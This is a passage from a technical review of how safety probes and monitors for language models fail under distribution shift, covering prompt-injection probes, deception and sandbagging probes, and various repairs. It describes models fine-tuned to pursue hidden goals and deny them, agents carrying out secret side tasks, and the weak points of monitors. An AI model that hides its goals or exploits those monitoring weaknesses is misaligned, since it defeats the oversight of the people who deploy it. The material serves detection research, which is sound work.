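The studies differ in what "causal selection" removes. In both forecasting studies, all the inputs precede the target, so there are no effects to discard. PC₁ and PCMCI instead remove inputs that seem redundant, which doesn't reduce accuracy if the independence tests are right, even when conditions stay the same. These studies therefore mostly measure the benefit of discarding redundant information. Nastl and Hardt's datasets often include both causes and effects of the target, and their causal sets exclude the effects, many of which are informative, so their comparison measures the accuracy lost by discarding useful information.

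| Study | Candidate inputs | Training data | Test conditions | Result of causal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | 7 to 7,491 | people, patients or schools from some groups | a group left out | worse or equal in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Ganesh S. and colleagues | 3,978 | 150 storms | 55 recent storms | better with linear regression |
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary weather | 8 weather variables | up to two years of hourly data | later periods | errors 0.1 to 0.35 points below those with all weather |
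| Zhang and colleagues, extreme weather | 8 weather variables | five years of hourly data | unusual heat, cold or precipitation | lowest or joint lowest error in 2 of 6 comparisons |

Sample size probably also explains part of the pattern. With 3,978 inputs and 150 storms, a linear regression can easily fit coincidences, and almost any sensible reduction in inputs will help. The electricity models had thousands of hours of data and only eight weather variables, and they gained little from feature selection. Most of the tabular datasets are large by comparison, and Reddy and colleagues could draw subsets of 40,000 rows from each of their eight datasets. But the number of inputs can't fully explain the pattern, because models using all features also did better in the two intensive-care tasks, which had 7,491 features. Boosted trees, which Nastl and Hardt included, choose inputs as they train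 and can ignore many useless ones, whereas ordinary linear regression gives every input a weight. That would also fit the weaker result for random forests on the cyclone data.

The size of the shift doesn't explain the disagreement, since the favourable results come from some of the mildest shifts. Size matters more when a cue's meaning reverses, which none of these studies tested. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) created such reversals artificially in medical data. Methods designed for changing environments beat ordinary training significantly only when the false cue was extremely strong in the training data. Ordinary models then relied on the cue completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, the specialised methods were far less accurate than a model trained on data without the false cue.

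## Restricting or editing what a monitor reads

Developers can delete sparse-autoencoder features, directions in activation space or whole layers from the activations a probe reads, but none of these corresponds exactly to a cue such as formatting. By contrast, a column in a table of patient records has a fixed meaning, so a researcher who drops it knows what information was removed. Deletion has helped probes when the cue was known and easy to separate from the label, but it has done very little to address differences between datasets.

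### Seven repairs for a prompt-attack probe

Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap in AUC between shuffled tests and tests on a left-out dataset. The gap was 8.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the methods delete part of the input. One removes from the activations the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, then trains the safety probe. The other zeroes the sparse-autoencoder features flagged as shortcuts. A third method, domain-adversarial training, learns a representation from which a second classifier can't easily guess the dataset. The other four change how much each training example counts.

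| Repair | Language model | Change on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 16 dataset directions | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.75 |
| Set 22 flagged features to zero | Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |
| Domain-adversarial training | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 |
| Weight examples by inverse dataset size | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 |
| Weight by inverse square root of dataset size | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 |
| Balance attack categories | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 |
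| Balance malicious and harmless texts | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 or −0.1 |

These changes aren't directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap. They appear to be changes in accuracy rather than AUC, because Fomin also reports them for wholly malicious datasets, where AUC is undefined. The best result, 0.7 points, is also for Gemma alone, whose own gap was 8.0 points. But 0.7 points is small as a change in accuracy too, since Gemma's sparse-autoencoder probe was only 76.2% accurate on left-out datasets. Fomin tuned the repairs only moderately and doesn't rule out better settings for domain-adversarial training.

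Removing the dataset directions clearly reduced accuracy, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify datasets must also help to detect attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a large set of injections in e-mails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the injections are in tool outputs. If the overall figure weights datasets by size, the other fifteen must have lost nearly 4 points on average.

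Overlapping directions would explain this pattern. Suppose an attack shifts the activations by a vector $a$ of length 1, and $u$ is a direction of length 1 that identifies a dataset. Deleting $u$ leaves

$$a-(a\cdot u)\,u,\qquad\text{which has length }\sqrt{1-(a\cdot u)^2}.$$

The shift keeps 95% of its length if the cosine $a\cdot u$ is 0.3, but only 44% if it is 0.9. The cosine may be high for InjecAgent, because its attacks occur in the same tool-call formatting that identifies the dataset. Fomin reports a 9.2% overlap between the probe's weights and the 16 directions. This seems to be a share of squared length, because the matching figure for random directions is $16/4{,}096$. If so, the overlapping part is about 30% as long as the whole weight vector.

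Deleting individual features can have little effect when the remaining features carry the same information. When Fomin removed the 14 flagged features from the Llama probe, its AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.866. (The appendix describes this AUC as an average over datasets with both classes, while the main text calls it pooled.) Suppose 20 features each equal a dataset marker plus independent noise, and the marker and each noise term have variance 1. The best linear combination of $n$ such features accounts for $n/(n+1)$ of the marker's variance, which is 95% with all 20 features and 86% with the 6 that remain after deleting 14.

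The deletion also left most of the flagged features in the probe. The 14 deleted features came from the 50 with the largest weights, but the same cutoff flags 86 of the top 200 (43%), so at least 72 remained. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence on the score. In Fomin's example of a role-play jailbreak, a feature with a weight of 1.77 added 10.79 to the score because it was very active, while one with a weight of 5.97 added only 2.29. The experiment shows that removing a few prominent shortcuts doesn't help, but it provides little evidence about whether removing all of them would.

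Moving the probe had larger effects on individual datasets than most of the repairs. Fomin's standard probe reads the last token of the user's message. Moving it to the last token of the whole prompt raised its detection rate from 43% to 65% on HarmBench requests but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail attacks. Replacing raw activations with sparse-autoencoder features lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 74.5% on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 68.3% to 76.2% on Gemma. A developer can't tell in advance which choice suits a new source of prompts.

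Sparse-autoencoder features may also fail to separate a shortcut from the real signal. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three concepts, in which the label depends only on the first. Each training example combines the second concept with either the first or the third, so the absence of the third predicts the label as well as the presence of the first does. When the first and third appear together at test time, even sparse autoencoders trained with the true concept values fail to reconstruct them. Sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, succeeds. If an autoencoder mixes the concepts, a developer can't remove the shortcut by deleting a single feature.

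### Choosing directions for a deception probe

A developer can also start with no directions and add only those that seem likely to transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with probes for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained on role-played deception and tested on two datasets about insider trading, Report and Confirm, and one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). They averaged the layer 15 activations over each reply and represented the averages by their first 100 principal components (directions of greatest variation).

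A probe that read all the activations had an AUC of 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes that used just the 100 components but were trained on the new datasets scored at least 0.869 on all three. The components therefore contain the information, but the probe trained on role-play weights them badly.

To see how much a better choice of components could gain, Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search:

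1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component, train a probe on the role-play data with the enlarged set, and measure its AUC on labelled examples from the new dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until no addition improves the AUC by more than 0.001.

They evaluated the result on other examples from the new dataset. The search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. The last row of the table shows the results of a second method, which uses no data from the new dataset.

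| What the probe reads | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components from the greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The greedy search shows that a probe trained on role-play data can transfer well if it reads the right components. A probe using the same number of components chosen by variance did far worse on Report and sandbagging. The search isn't a practical method, because it needs labelled examples from the new dataset, and a developer who had those could train on them directly.

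Yoo and Skapars tried two obvious rankings to find these components, but neither worked reliably. They first ranked components by the size of their weights in a probe trained on role-play, and the top ones transferred about as badly as the full activations. They then ranked them by their weights in a probe trained on the new dataset, which worked well on Report but did worse than chance on sandbagging.

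A likely reason is that neither ranking accounts for whether a component shifts in the same direction in both datasets. For example, a simple probe might weight each of three components by how far it shifts between honest and deceptive training replies. Each component's contribution to separating the new replies is then the product of its shifts in the two datasets.

| Component | Shift in role-play | Shift in new dataset | Contribution |
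|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | +1 |

A ranks first on role-play and B ranks first on the new dataset, but both make the probe worse than chance. C, the only useful component, ranks first on neither. Finding C requires comparing signs across datasets, which resembles the search for invariant feature sets. Yoo and Skapars had only one training dataset, so they couldn't make this comparison without using the test data.

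A language model judged the components instead. For each one, the model was given the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in two separate runs. A probe that read these 19 closed 78% of the distance to the greedy result on Report and 25% on sandbagging. On Confirm, most methods did about equally well because there was little room to improve.

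The gain on Report is large, and the 81 rejected components did worse than the 19 chosen ones on all three datasets. But an AUC of 0.662 on sandbagging is too low for a useful monitor. The results also come from one language model, at a layer that earlier work had picked because it transferred well. A comparison with random sets of 19 components would show more clearly how much the judge's ratings contribute.

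### A robot monitor that reads named features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) restricts a monitor to features with a recognisable meaning. The monitor checks for failures in a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A sparse-autoencoder feature gets the name of a concept, such as "bowl grasped", if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature fires and the feature fires on at least 5% of the concept's occurrences. For each named feature, the monitor records whether the feature is on, how often it was on over three recent periods, and how often it switches on or off. A logistic model turns these numbers into a failure score.

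The comparison monitor reads all the activations and their running averages. Ahmed and colleagues tested both monitors on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy, using starting positions and tasks that the monitors had not seen. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the percentage of successful attempts with a false alarm. The fused version takes the largest of three scores computed from the named features.

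| Set of tasks | All activations | Named features | Named features, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.00 (2) | 1.00 (3) | 1.00 (2) |
| Object | 0.91 (7) | 0.89 (5) | 0.93 (9) |
| Goal | 0.92 (7) | 0.92 (5) | 0.97 (2) |

Restricting the monitor to named features barely hurts detection here, which is useful because the alarms then come with an explanation. The restriction doesn't clearly improve detection, since the confidence intervals overlap and the Object and Goal tests contain only 20 to 25 failures each.

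The timing of the alarms differs more. Between 7% and 21% of the fused monitor's alarms came before the failure began, compared with 29% to 38% for the monitor that reads all activations on Spatial and Object. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their monitor responds to the failure and not to early differences between attempts. An early alarm would then be a sign of a shortcut, such as recognising a task at which the robot often fails.

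But an early alarm can also be a correct forecast. Ahmed and colleagues date the start of a failure to the earlier of two points, the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached the stage that the failed one never reaches. An arm that misses the bowl may have been off course well before that step. The monitor that reads all activations raised an alarm in only 2% of successful Spatial attempts and 7% of successful Object attempts, so its early alarms must reflect something related to the outcome, which could be either the arm's error or the difficulty of the scene.

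Running the policy many times from the same starting position would help separate these explanations. If early scores were higher in the attempts that later failed, the scene's difficulty couldn't be the reason. The published comparison also changes two things at once, since the fused monitor differs from the other in both its inputs and how it combines scores.

Ahmed and colleagues ruled out one simple shortcut. Failed attempts usually last longer, so a monitor could do well just by measuring time. On OpenVLA, a rule that raises the alarm once an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones reacted 49 to 148 steps after the failure began. The monitor with named features reacted after 17 to 28 steps.

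### Projecting a direction out

A stricter check on a probe is to remove its direction from the running model and see whether the behaviour stops. If $u$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the check replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

and lets the model continue. This is a test of necessity. The more common test, steering, adds a multiple of $u$ to the activations, but a large enough push in a related direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use $u$.

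An independent researcher applied the necessity check to refusal and sycophancy in four families of language models. Almost all the probes detected the behaviour well, with an AUC of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and steering worked for all of them. The table shows whether removing the direction reduced the behaviour in three of the families.

| Behaviour | Difference between class averages | Logistic regression |
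|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 | yes | yes |
| Refusal, Gemma-2 | no, rose by 3 points | yes |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3 | yes | no |
| Refusal, Mistral | no (AUC only 0.49) | no at three of four checkpoints |

A direction computed as the difference between class averages can include a confound such as formality or length. On Gemma-2, one researcher removed the largest source of variation within the classes and recomputed the direction. Projecting out the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

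In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a probe for true and false statements. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and removed the probe's direction at layer 20, which changed 18.1% of its true-or-false answers. To find which sparse-autoencoder features were responsible, they ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly the answer would respond to a small change in each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The next table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen in different ways.

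| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| By match with the probe and activity together | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Closest match with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Largest effect of a small change | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone don't reveal which features the model uses. Fomin's ablation has the same weakness because it flags features by weight alone. The first row shows, however, that the weights become a good guide when combined with how active each feature is.

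The changed answers also show that the check may provide little evidence about deception. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only four from "false" to "true". The model became more inclined to answer "false" but not more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Even a clear pass doesn't prove that detection will transfer. In the earlier example, a probe learned $w=d+c$, the sum of the shift $d$ for lying and the shift $c$ for an instruction to lie. If $d$ and $c$ both have length 1 and are still at right angles, projecting out $w$ turns $d$ into $\tfrac12 d-\tfrac12 c$. This removes half of the component along $d$, which may be enough to stop the lie and so let the probe pass. But an unprompted lie and a true answer given despite the instruction both raise the probe's score by 1, so no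 threshold can flag the lie without also flagging the true answer.

The check measures what the model does on the tested prompts, so it does not show whether the direction has the same relation to the label in other data, which transfer depends on. Tiwari and colleagues did not test their probe on new datasets.

A detector that fails the check can still be useful. Later layers may rebuild the information that the projection removed, or the probe may read a by-product that reliably accompanies the behaviour but that the model never uses. In the policy π0.5, for example, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that reliably predicts that the arm will move in a certain direction, but holding the feature at a high value cut the share of such movements from 36% to 6%. The monitor that read this policy's named features still detected failures with an AUC of 0.991.

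### Features that people judge irrelevant

Samuel Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to remove irrelevant features from classifiers built on language models. SHIFT finds the sparse-autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's output, and a person inspects each one to decide whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT then switches off the irrelevant features, and the developer can train the classifier further on the original data.

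The task was to tell nurses from professors using short biographies. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Critics later repeated the task with simpler methods.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 63 | not given |
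| SHIFT, 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 76 |
| Only the 10 features at the embedding layer switched off | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93 | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5 | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Training data without the correlation | 93 | not given |

SHIFT recovers nearly all the performance lost to the biased data and is the clearest success for deletion among these experiments. The critics object that the task is too easy to show what the method adds. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies works about as well, without any sparse autoencoder. At layer 4, the layer SHIFT's probe uses, deleting these words does slightly worse than SHIFT, so part of the best result from word deletion comes from moving the probe. Most of SHIFT's benefit also comes from the ten features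 at the embedding layer, which mainly represent individual words, so SHIFT may be an elaborate way of deleting words.

SHIFT can at least reveal a cue that nobody had suspected, whereas a developer has to know about a cue before deleting its words. But the tests so far have mostly involved pairs such as gender and profession, which are much easier to separate than doing what a user wants and doing what looks good to the user. The critics suggest that using SHIFT to build a better deception probe would be a convincing test. Yoo and Skapars's experiment comes close to this, but it uses a language model instead of a human judge and principal components instead of sparse-autoencoder features.

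Gender is also an unusually convenient shortcut because it is easy to name and has nothing to do with what makes someone a nurse. The refusal wording that Feng and colleagues suppressed in guard models was similarly well defined, since they could insert it into a response and see the verdict change. The source of a prompt is harder to isolate because it affects format, topic, length and type of attack. Someone inspecting a feature for e-mail formatting would have to decide whether it is irrelevant, which is difficult because e-mails are a common place to hide an injection.

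### Inputs chosen by independence tests

None of these experiments selects inputs with conditional-independence tests, and a brief search found no monitor whose inputs were chosen that way and that was then tested in new conditions. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, use a causal graph over readable prompt attributes to help a guardrail recover the true intent of a disguised query, but they learn the graph with a neural network rather than with such tests.

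The nearest case is Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, who selected features for judging whether film reviews are positive. The method, called model-X knockoffs, is related to conditional randomisation. It generates an artificial copy of every feature that keeps the correlations with the other features but doesn't use the label. A classifier then trains on the originals and the copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy, the statistic is

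$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j| .$$

If a feature carries no information about the label beyond the other features, it is interchangeable with its copy, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the method selects all features with $W_j\ge t$, for the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

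$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q .$$

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 features from Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences and $q=0.1$. The method selected 129 features with a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative values as misleading, but the theory predicts that some merely irrelevant features will have such values.

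The guarantee also depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which fits poorly because sparse-autoencoder features are never negative and many are zero on most texts. The method can also reject a feature that duplicates another, so rejection does not establish the paper's claim that the other 75% of features are "noise or spurious".

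The selection would keep shortcuts, which is the more serious problem for a safety monitor. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the label within one dataset, so a formatting marker that does so would pass. Enkhbayar reports accuracy only on the training sentences (77.4%), so the experiment doesn't show how well the selected features predict sentiment in new reviews, let alone in reviews from another source.

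## Keeping all inputs and training against the shortcut

Deleting the inputs that carry a shortcut cue works only if the classifier can do without them, but traces of a prompt's source are spread across a model's activations. A developer can instead keep every input and change the training, by penalising the classifier for depending on the cue, giving more weight to texts where the cue points to the wrong label, or collecting data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. These methods don't require knowing which inputs carry the cue, though they each have other requirements.

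| Approach | What the developer must know or have |
|---|---|
| Deleting inputs | which inputs carry the shortcut |
| Selecting invariant feature sets | environments in which the shortcut's relation to the label differs |
| Dependence penalty | the shortcut's name and its value for each training text |
| Reweighting by errors | an ordinary classifier whose mistakes are mostly texts on which a shortcut fails |
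| Broader training data | a sample of conditions in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label |

### A penalty for a known cue

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score, $Y$ the label and $V$ a cue such as formatting. If the label causes the text, the developer can minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(X),V\mid Y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error, $D$ measures how strongly score and cue depend on each other among texts with the same label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. (If the text causes the label, $D$ should compare all texts regardless of label.)

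Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) proposed a penalty of this kind in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*. The auxiliary labels record the cue for each training example and aren't needed once the classifier is in use. They measure dependence with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of scores in two groups, such as attacks with and without the formatting. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the two average scores.

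A small example shows why it can help to keep an input that carries nothing but the shortcut. Let $Y$ be 1 for attacks and −1 for harmless texts, in equal numbers. Suppose one activation is $h_1=S+F$ and another is $h_2=F$, where $S$ is the label plus standard normal noise, and $F$ is a formatting cue that equals the label in 90% of training texts. A linear score is then

$$a h_1+b h_2=aS+(a+b)F .$$

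Among texts with the same label, the average score differs by $2(a+b)$ between the two formats. The penalty therefore pushes $b$ towards $-a$, so that the second activation cancels the formatting in the first. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labels correctly.

| Classifier | Formatting as in training | Formatting reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both activations | 93 | 51 |
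| $h_2$ deleted | 93 | 55 |
| Both activations, strong penalty | 84 | 84 |

Deleting the activation that contains only formatting barely helps, and it makes the correction impossible.

Makar and colleagues report, from theory and experiments, that such penalties improve performance under distribution shift. They also report that the penalties make better use of small samples than ordinary regularisation does, even when there is no shortcut. They focus on tasks where a classifier could in principle ignore the cue and still be as accurate as any other on familiar data. In the example, ignoring the cue makes the classifier less accurate on familiar data, and the penalty lowers accuracy by nine points until conditions change. A developer who chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on familiar data would therefore set it to zero.

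The discrepancy penalty also splits each training batch into groups, one for every combination of label and cue value. With the source dataset as the cue, Fomin's 17 datasets would form 23 groups, so a batch of 64 texts would average fewer than three per group. Datasets also differ in more than formatting. If one contains blatant attacks and another subtle ones, the penalty discourages the classifier from scoring the blatant ones higher. Domain-adversarial training, which has a similar aim, barely helped Fomin's probe.

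### Cues measured on a scale

Splitting into groups doesn't work for a cue such as length, which has many values. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, use conditional distance correlation instead. It checks whether texts with similar cue values also have similar scores. Let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between the scores of texts $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ the distance between their cue values. Among texts with the same label, the distance covariance is

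$$\mathcal V^2=\operatorname{mean}_{ij}(a_{ij}b_{ij})+\operatorname{mean}_{ij}(a_{ij})\operatorname{mean}_{ij}(b_{ij})-2\operatorname{mean}_i(\bar a_i\bar b_i),$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are text $i$'s average distances from all the texts. Take four attacks, two with a cue value of 1 and two with 0. If the first two score 0.9 and the others 0.5, the result is $0.2+0.1-0.2=0.1$. If each pair contains one score of 0.9 and one of 0.5, it is $0.1+0.1-0.2=0$. Dividing by the spread of the scores and of the cue turns this into a correlation, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. For a label with many values, such as a harm rating, the averages give more weight to texts with similar labels.

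Kavak and colleagues study the case where the label causes the input. They prove that if a prediction is independent of the unwanted variables given the label, then the label affects the prediction only through its direct effect on the input. This guarantee covers only the variables that the developer lists. For example, penalizing a classifier's dependence on length does not reduce its dependence on formatting unless the two are correlated.

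The researchers tested the method on three image tasks, training on data in which a cue was falsely correlated with the answer and testing on data without that correlation. In photographs of faces, the model estimated the pose, and the cue was the direction of the light. In simple drawings, it estimated an object's vertical position, and the cue was the horizontal position. On both tasks the method did about as well as two existing kernel penalties. In the third task, the model estimated the rotation of a simulated solid whose position, brightness and size were all misleading cues. The method did slightly better than one kernel penalty there, and the other did poorly. These results are medians of five runs. The researchers also knew every cue value exactly, which is easier for lighting in a controlled photograph than for the tone of a prompt.

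The method's main practical advantage is that it has only one setting to tune besides $\lambda$, while the kernel methods have three. With five candidate values per setting, that means 5 combinations instead of 125. But its computation grows with the cube of the batch size, compared with the square for the kernel methods.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

If nobody has recorded the cue, an ordinary classifier's mistakes may reveal where it fails. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, combine this idea with counterfactual reasoning in what they call a causally calibrated classifier. It trains in two stages:

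1. Fine-tune BERT, a small language model, on the task with a penalty that makes its 128 or 150 final features uncorrelated.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, then retrain that layer with new example weights and a term that rewards "causal" features.

To score feature $j$, the method sets it to zero and looks at the prediction again. The aim is to estimate the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient for the correct label, which is at least

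$$\max\big[0,\;P(\text{correct label with } j)-P(\text{correct label without } j)\big].$$

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the probability of a *wrong* label without the feature. This looks like a slip, because it would reward features whose removal makes no difference.)

A shortcut that the classifier relies on heavily will get a high score, since the score measures a feature's effect on the classifier's output, not on the label. The method therefore uses weights on the training texts to separate shortcuts from causes. Within each class, it treats correctly classified texts as the majority, for which the shortcut works, and misclassified texts as the minority. It then weights each text by the inverse of its group's size. If the first stage classifies 950 of 1,000 attacks correctly, each of the 50 misclassified attacks counts 19 times as much as a correctly classified one.

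The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the classifier handles worst. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of an identity such as gender or race. In the training data, 16% of comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine how two sentences are related, and the cue is negation words, which suggest a contradiction. In the other two datasets, the cues are the writing style of a Yelp review and an irrelevant passage in a beer review.

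| Method | Groups known in training? | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 57.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| JTT (retrain with more weight on errors) | no | 69.3 | 72.6 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| AFR (the same, last layer only) | no | 68.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| Causally calibrated | no | 70.7 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| Group DRO | yes | 69.9 | 77.7 | – | – |
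| DFR (last layer retrained on a small set with known groups) | yes | 70.1 | 74.7 | – | – |

The calibrated classifier has the best result among the methods that don't use groups in training, and on CivilComments it slightly beats the two that do. Its overall accuracy there fell from 92.6% to 90.0%. Most of the gain seems to come from reweighting, since JTT, which has no causal term, achieves 11.9 of the 13.3 points. On Yelp, the causal term alone improved on ordinary training by 0.8 points, making the features uncorrelated improved on it by 1.6, and using all the components improved on it by 3.7. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once. The reported percentages are consistent with a worst group of about 230 to 240 Yelp reviews, so a two-point difference is about five reviews.

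The method needs no group labels in training, but its settings differ between datasets. The weight of the causal term is 0.1 on CivilComments and 3 on Yelp, and Zhou and Zhu don't explain how they chose these values. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy would require a validation set with group labels, so someone would have to know the shortcut already.

Reweighting would probably help a prompt-attack probe less. If the probe classifies 99% of its training texts correctly, the remaining 1% must cover every situation in which its shortcuts fail. That 1% would also include mislabelled texts, each with about 99 times the normal weight. If a template occurs only in malicious training texts, there are no benign examples of it to reweight.

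### A broad collection of falsehoods

A developer who can't name the shortcuts can still try to collect data in which few of them work. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), a second paper on lie detection led by Hollinsworth, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each with its own format or subject. The families include question answering, negotiations, social-deduction games and tool use. The label is whether the assistant's final reply states something that the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training data, the transcript or common knowledge shows that the reply is false.

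The dataset is balanced as well as varied. Most transcripts contain an earlier reply followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and either the earlier reply or the final one can be honest or false. The final reply is false in 48% of transcripts with an honest earlier reply and 52% of those with a deceptive one, so an earlier lie barely helps predict a later one. In 39,250 transcripts, the final answer is a stock phrase whose truth depends entirely on the context. The researchers also removed transcripts until message count and reply length were similar for both labels. Every family contains both labels in equal numbers, so recognising the family doesn't help predict the label, whereas recognising the dataset does in Fomin's collection.

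The researchers tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, instructions for a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the answers "No" and "Yes", which cancels anything that raises both equally. The best AUC was 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that read the agent's actions. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe on the largest Qwen agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 did. They set these thresholds on the test data, so a deployed probe might not match those rates. Commercial models might have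 been stronger baselines, but their safety filters blocked many requests.

The agents had read secret instructions that the text monitors had not seen, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting an instruction to misbehave. The test limits how well this would work by counting steps before the side task begins as harmless. A probe that detected only the instruction would give every step in a run with that instruction the same high score. Its AUC would be between 0.81 and 0.85 on SHADE-Arena, depending on the agent, and at most 0.73 on BashArena. The probes must therefore also use other information, which could partly be the length of the transcript, since harmful steps come later.

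### Hidden goals

A harder test used eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from the same model's true denials of goals it didn't have. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers.

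| Hidden behaviour | AUC, probe | AUC, model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one cloud provider to business customers | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
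| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The medians are almost equal, both about 0.91. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, and the model's own answer caught 39%. For this purpose, training on 163,016 transcripts was no better overall than asking the model a question and reading its probabilities.

The researchers suggest that the maths model may not believe it has a hidden goal when nothing in the conversation reminds it. Adding an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation raised the probe's AUC from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But even without the example, the model's own answer did better than the probe, so the probe wasn't using all the relevant information available.

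The cloud-provider model can be used to check for shortcuts because it has its goal only when a line in the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. For other users, the same denial is true, so a probe that responded only to falsehood should have an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.745, so the subject of the question, or some leftover effect of the fine-tuning, also seems to raise the score. This rarely matters in practice, since the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones.

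### Whether variety removes shortcuts

To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of training transcripts fixed and changed the number of families they came from. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised the AUC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.05. With 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed it by at most 0.005. Increasing the number of transcripts from 39,000 to 153,000 raised it by less than 0.03 in eleven of twelve comparisons and by 0.175 in the other. So beyond a modest number of families, adding transcripts helped more than adding families. However, no family is large enough to supply 39,000 transcripts alone, so a single family could not be tested at that size. Also, 19 of the 28 families follow the same recipe of adding a question to an existing conversation, so going from 14 to 28 may not double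 the variety.

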